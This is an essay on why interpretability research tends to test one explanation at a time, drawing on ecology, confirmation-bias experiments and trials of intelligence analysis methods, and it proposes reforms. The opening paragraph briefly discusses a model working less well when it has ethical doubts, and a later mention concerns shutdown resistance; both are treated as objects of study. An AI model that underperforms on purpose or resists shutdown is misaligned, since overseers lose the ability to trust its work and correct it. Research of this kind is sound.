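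Counting completed tasks would still not show whether the doubts came before the loss of effort. A probe for ethical doubt could help establish the order, even in runs where the model never voices doubt. If weakening the direction the probe detects closed the gap without improving scores on the capabilities version, that would be much better evidence that doubts caused the weaker work.

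## Why single-hypothesis studies remain common

Researchers compared several explanations of shutdown resistance partly because others disputed the first one, but many interpretability papers seem to test only the explanation they propose. The evidence for this pattern is indirect, as is most of the evidence about its causes. The causes matter because they determine which remedies could work. For example, asking researchers to think of more rival explanations won't help much if the main obstacle is the time it takes to test them.

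### How common they are

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024, including some of the field's best known. Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For example, when a researcher patches an attention head, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant path.

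| What the audit looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section listing the identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A score presented as causal evidence without the assumptions it needs | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The three papers with partial tests checked how sensitive their results were to some change. Only two papers clearly separated scores from assumptions. Both were critiques of interpretability methods, and one was the study of misleading patches in GPT-2. In the other papers, a reader could not easily tell what else had to be true for a good score to support the claim. Their experiments could still have failed, since a proposed circuit can always turn out to be unfaithful.

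Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and one person coded them. Two other people then coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the place of publication, and neither found a section on identification assumptions. An abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this is weak evidence about the full papers. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement on this question was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

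Neither this audit nor the earlier one by Joshi and colleagues counted how many rival mechanisms each paper tested. A paper could list its assumptions and still test only one mechanism, or compare four algorithms without listing any assumptions.

In *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, the ecologists Betini, Avgar and Fryxell (2017) counted single-hypothesis studies among 100 papers sampled at regular intervals from five leading journals between 2001 and 2011.

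| Hypotheses tested | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| One | 51 |
| Two | 14 |
| More than two | 8 |

The detailed counts give 22 papers with more than one hypothesis, although the abstract says 21. Only four of those 22 tested hypotheses that excluded each other. In 12 of the 51 papers with one hypothesis, the only alternative was no effect. Ecologists learn Chamberlin's method from textbooks and graduate exams, so knowing it is evidently not enough to make people use it. If most interpretability papers do test a single explanation, the field is not unusual.

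### The habit of looking for cases that fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. Many people guessed "even numbers that go up by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and heard "yes" every time. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong rule.

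Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases you expect to fit a hypothesis is often sensible. Whether this works depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher labels a sparse autoencoder feature "Texas". One per cent of texts are about Texas, and the feature is active on 1% of texts, but only half of those are about Texas. The feature is therefore inactive on half of the texts about Texas, so testing one of them has a 50% chance of revealing the mistake. A random text about something else has only about a 0.5% chance of activating the feature and revealing the mistake.

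Suppose the feature responds to every American state. Texts about Texas always activate it, so they can't show that the label "Texas" is wrong. The researcher is in the same position as Wason's participants. Random texts would eventually reveal the mistake, but a text about Oklahoma would do so immediately. The researcher has little reason to try Oklahoma before thinking of the rival label "American states".

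People who weigh evidence professionally may be less prone to confirmation bias. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each task gave them two hypotheses and a table showing whether each of 12 pieces of evidence agreed with each hypothesis. The researchers chose the evidence so that people who counted only supporting items would pick a different hypothesis from people who also considered contrary ones. By this measure, 12 participants relied only on supporting evidence, nine relied only on contrary evidence, and 41 balanced the two.

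By contrast, 34 of 55 students and staff at a British university relied only on supporting evidence when they saw the same kind of table. The two groups also differed in age, sex and education, so training may not explain the difference. Because the researchers supplied both hypotheses, they could not tell whether the analysts would have thought of the second one themselves.

Some scientists hold on to their theories, as Chamberlin feared. Betini and colleagues describe how Ian Mitroff repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists before and during the Apollo missions. The scientists whose colleagues considered them most attached to their theories about the Moon kept those theories even when the missions produced overwhelming evidence against them.

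Researchers may also test a single hypothesis because they lack alternatives, which is a different problem from being reluctant to give one up. *Popperian ecology is a delusion* (2024) argues that ecologists usually explain new patterns with old ideas, especially competition and predation. If interpretability researchers do the same, weighing the evidence more fairly would not supply the missing rival hypotheses, but asking researchers for them might. According to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, people naturally find reasons for explanations they favour, but can produce reasons against them when someone requires it.

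### Tools, costs and incentives

Many interpretability tools score one explanation at a time. Causal scrubbing gives a percentage for a single hypothesis, and faithfulness measures a single circuit. Vilas and colleagues warn that the available technology can determine which questions researchers ask. They also observe that many studies treat finding the parts that affect a behaviour as a full explanation of it. Hu and colleagues describe a similar tendency to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level a method returned promising results. Someone who ablates attention heads will probably find some important heads, and may then not consider explanations at other levels.

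Ecologists already have tools for comparing hypotheses, so their papers can help show whether tools are the main cause of single-hypothesis studies. One such tool is the Akaike information criterion, which scores each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter. Yet only 22 of the 100 papers tested several hypotheses, and only nine of those used any formal comparison. Li and colleagues, by contrast, used ordinary probes and patches to compare four algorithms for tracking shuffles. One-score tools make it easy to test a single explanation, but researchers can use them to compare several, and better tools would not necessarily change what researchers do.

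Researchers may be more likely to look for alternative explanations after a well-known failure of their method. In the larger sample that Lin and Liu collected, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction presented scores as causal evidence without the necessary assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published examples of misleading patches have made patching researchers more careful. The numbers are small and come from abstracts, but they fit this explanation.

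Testing more hypotheses can also require a much larger experiment. Betini and colleagues cite the ecologist Henry Wilbur, who studied how pond species affect one another using 16 treatments with four tanks each, for a total of 64. Wilbur started every species at the same density, although density might have affected the results. Testing three densities for each of four species would have taken 3⁴ = 81 treatments and 324 tanks.

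Patching an attention head takes much less work than filling a pond for an ecology experiment. If the work of running experiments were the main obstacle, interpretability researchers should test several hypotheses more often than ecologists do. Counting studies in both fields would show whether they do. In interpretability, the larger obstacle is probably describing each rival hypothesis in enough detail to derive a prediction from it. Wu and colleagues had to prove new results about permutations before they could compare their explanation with the earlier two. AI systems can do some of this work, but the hypotheses they generate are still unreliable.

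Testing more rival hypotheses also doesn't always require more experiments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished three recall mechanisms with a single patch because each mechanism would produce a different word. Betini and colleagues similarly recommend that ecologists first decide which hypotheses are plausible, then measure only what distinguishes them.

They also blame the publication process. A paper with one hypothesis is easier to explain and review, and editors may distrust results that contradict established ideas. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. A direct test would compare reviewers' ratings of two versions of the same paper, one that presents only the successful hypothesis and one that also reports its rivals.

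Peer reviewers accepted both the matrix and the coset explanations of the permutation networks, and a major conference published the critique of misleading patches. Interpretability researchers can therefore publish rival explanations, but they often do so in a separate paper that attacks an earlier one. This rewards the first team for a positive result and leaves others to look for alternatives. Smaller objections may never appear in a paper. Lan and colleagues note that failed replications and useful criticisms are scattered across social media, private messages and chat servers, where researchers can easily miss them.

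The lack of known correct answers makes these problems worse, because a researcher who proposes a mechanism for a language model may never learn whether it was right. This is a better explanation for why errors persist than for why researchers test only one hypothesis. Comparing rival hypotheses is one of the few ways to find a mistake without a known answer, so researchers should have more reason to do it.

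### In defence of testing one explanation

Researchers may need to explore before they can list sensible rival hypotheses. Lan and colleagues think a new field should begin with flexible methods, since nobody yet knows what counts as good practice. They believe interpretability researchers have now learned enough to start setting standards, but they want those standards to be minimal and open to revision.

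Exploration justifies some claims better than others. *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* (2021) addresses the objection that scientists have made many important discoveries without hypotheses. It argues that a hypothesis can come from a dream or a scribbled notebook, but someone still has to test it. An exploratory paper can reasonably report that an attention head seems to copy names and leave alternative explanations for later, but a paper that claims to have found the mechanism needs to test them.

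Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by studying a network's smallest parts without a theory and building explanations from the bottom up. Vilas and colleagues reply that exploration also depends on assumptions, because someone must choose which parts to examine, which inputs to use and which behaviours to measure. Neuroscientists once hoped to explain human abilities using detailed maps of the brain's connections, but according to Vilas and colleagues this largely failed, partly because one circuit rarely corresponds to one ability.

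An explanation may also be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from answering in French. If adjusting one direction works on a wide range of prompts, the developer may not care whether the direction represents French or a broader property. Practical work in ecology seems to follow this reasoning. Betini and colleagues classified 20 papers as motivated by an application, and none of them tested more than one hypothesis, while 15 had no hypothesis.

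This defence works only if someone has tested the prediction or control directly. Vilas and colleagues cite research on layers that seemed to store facts in a GPT model, where locating a fact did not mean that changing those layers would edit it successfully. A method that works today may also fail on new inputs for reasons that can't be understood without knowing the correct mechanism.

A field can also compare rival hypotheses even if each paper tests only one, as Johnson argued against Chamberlin. This happened with the permutation networks, but they were small enough for anyone to retrain. When a company studies a model whose internals only it can access, outsiders can suggest rival mechanisms but cannot patch the model to test them, so the company has a stronger obligation to test those mechanisms itself.

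### Does listing rivals reduce error?

Intelligence agencies have tried to make analysts consider rival explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to keep analysts from becoming attached to one. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence for them. This is close to Platt's emphasis on excluding hypotheses.

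Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups. One group received half a day of training in ACH and used it, while the other used whatever method they liked. Both groups had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe.

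The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, assuming the characteristics are independent. The Dengo tribe was larger, at 45% of the population against 30% for the Conda, but the evidence reduced its probability to 31%.

| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
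| Considered which evidence was most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training changed how the analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but not how often they were right. Neither group did well, given that random guessing would succeed one time in four. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, since a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction would fit the results.

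The scoring rule may be part of the problem. Suppose three findings each have a probability of 0.4 under hypothesis A and 0.5 under hypothesis B, and a fourth has a probability of 0.5 under A but only 0.05 under B. An analyst who marks anything below 0.5 as inconsistent would put three marks against A and one against B, or two if a serious inconsistency counts double. ACH would therefore favour B. But if the findings are independent, together they are about five times as probable under A:

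(0.4³ × 0.5) / (0.5³ × 0.05) = 5.12.

The rule also ignores how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, which may be why so few of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population. But only five of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, as ACH requires, and 19 combined it with supporting evidence. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, and strict use might have produced different results.

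The study of Dutch analysts gives another reason to doubt that contrary evidence is enough. When the researchers changed how credible some of the evidence was, the analysts should have changed their conclusions. Nearly all of those who balanced supporting and contrary evidence responded correctly, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did.

Other trials of ACH are not much more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students investigated a suspect who seemed guilty. Both the group trained in ACH and the comparison group preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias for ACH to correct. According to Dhami, Belton and colleagues, only about a third of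 the ACH group reported using the method's table.

Even the layout of the table may matter. In the 2024 university experiment, 62% of people who saw a table with hypotheses in columns, as ACH recommends, relied only on supporting evidence, compared with 67% of those who read the same information as text and 39% of those who saw a table with hypotheses in rows. The researchers suggest that rows make it easier to consider all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. Other researchers would need to replicate this result before anyone redesigned their tables.

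Listing rival hypotheses may still help. The 2019 trial gave both groups the same four hypotheses, so it compared two ways of judging a list and could not show whether having one helps. The evidence is better for simpler ways of considering alternatives. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people dismissed less of the evidence against their views after imagining how they would have reacted if it had supported those views. In a 2007 study, people judged probabilities more accurately when the question explicitly mentioned the alternative.

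ACH also leaves out the part of strong inference that matters most in a laboratory, which is choosing an experiment for which rival hypotheses predict different results. ACH users judge evidence they already have. The most relevant trial would use neural networks whose mechanisms the organisers know. Half of the participating researchers would have to write down three rival hypotheses and their predictions before running anything, while the other half worked as usual. The organisers could compare how often each group found the right mechanism and how long it took. They should also record whether the right mechanism was among the three hypotheses, to distinguish failures to think of it from failures to recognise it.

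### Reforms and their results

Researchers have proposed several reforms, which address different causes:

| Reform | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions behind causal claims | Scores that hide alternatives | A proposal, based on practice in economics |
| Fix thresholds before the analysis | Freedom to reinterpret failures | One project, with mixed results |
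| Test methods on networks with known mechanisms | No correct answers to check against | Useful results on small networks |
| Let outsiders review work continuously | Objections that never reach a paper | A proposal, with some informal precedents |
| Require separate evidence for each step of an explanation | Treating an important part as a mechanism | A proposal, based on the history of neuroscience |

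Lin and Liu want papers to say whether they make a causal claim, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test or challenge the main ones, and discuss what would follow if those failed. They apply this standard to the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name. Its discoverers would have had to state the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching does not activate other routes, and that the difference between two logits captures the behaviour.

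Listing assumptions is useful because denying one produces a rival hypothesis. Denying the second assumption gives the dormant-path explanation, which Makelov and colleagues raised later but the original paper could have tested. Economists already state assumptions this way. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the practice has not ended economists' disputes, and they don't measure whether it has made economists' conclusions more accurate. Because authors might copy standard wording without thinking, Lin and Liu ask reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail.

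In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer that reads sequences of brackets. The first allowed the network's answers to differ from those of the proposed algorithm by at most 0.0001. The measured difference was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold.

The network passed the other three tests, but McCann explains that it could not have failed them. One compared the network's weights with a specification made from those same weights. The other two compared the predicted and measured effects of changing parts of the network. McCann's original prediction method did badly, and its predictions tended to go in the wrong direction in three of five networks. McCann replaced it with a method that was mathematically guaranteed to match the measurements almost exactly. Setting a threshold in advance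 therefore does not make a test severe, especially if the researcher can still change the test.

The same thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the first network's explanation to four others trained from different starting weights. Three of the four gave nearly the same answers as the original, but the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing parts was 0.52 to 0.69, far below the required 0.99. This failure led McCann to propose that the networks hold similar information along rotated directions. Missing a fixed threshold can therefore lead a researcher to a new hypothesis, even though setting thresholds does not provide rival hypotheses at the start.

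**Networks with known mechanisms.** McCann also made a decoy by altering the part of the network that indicates how deeply the brackets are nested. The decoy's answers differed from the algorithm's almost 1,000 times as much as the real network's did, so the test easily rejected it. A decoy that gave the right answers by a different mechanism would have been harder to reject, and more like the rival explanations that researchers usually face.

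Earlier work provides better examples. Shi and colleagues tried their strict tests on circuits built by programmers, and Wu and colleagues tried the coset interventions on a network without useful cosets. Both teams learned something about a test because they already knew part of the answer. But as McCann points out, a network built from a written program contains what its programmer had in mind. Training may produce something much messier, so a method that works on built networks might still fail on trained ones.

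Lan and colleagues propose combining their platform for criticism with a system that traces each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone found a fault in one experiment, readers could see which other claims it affected. Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust such a system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

Researchers who disagree can also work together from the start. Betini and colleagues describe biologists who disagreed about niche construction, the idea that organisms shape their own evolution by changing their surroundings. When these biologists wrote a review together, they found that much of their dispute came from using the same terms differently. If the two permutation teams had written down together what each explanation predicted, they might have discovered sooner that their observations were compatible.

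Another option is blind analysis, which some physicists have used since the 1990s. One researcher hides the labels on the data so that the person analysing it cannot favour a particular result. In interpretability, a colleague could mix the team's proposed circuit with several alternatives, then have someone who doesn't know which circuit the team prefers judge the patching results. This would reduce bias in judging the alternatives, but somebody would still have to think of them.

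Hu and colleagues call most directly for rival hypotheses, and they treat each step towards a mechanism as a separate inference. In their view, before claiming to know what part of a network does, researchers should state the operation it performs and predict where and when changing it will have an effect. They should also predict which later activations will change and which will stay the same, and choose interventions for which competing explanations predict different results.

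Hu and colleagues support this with the history of neuroscience, where researchers moved from studying single cells that respond to faces to asking how populations of cells represent and use information. That history shows that the distinctions were useful, but not that interpretability researchers who follow the steps will make fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues do not expect one study to complete every step. Researchers could still test a single explanation in a paper, as long as they said which steps they had completed and which rival explanations remained.
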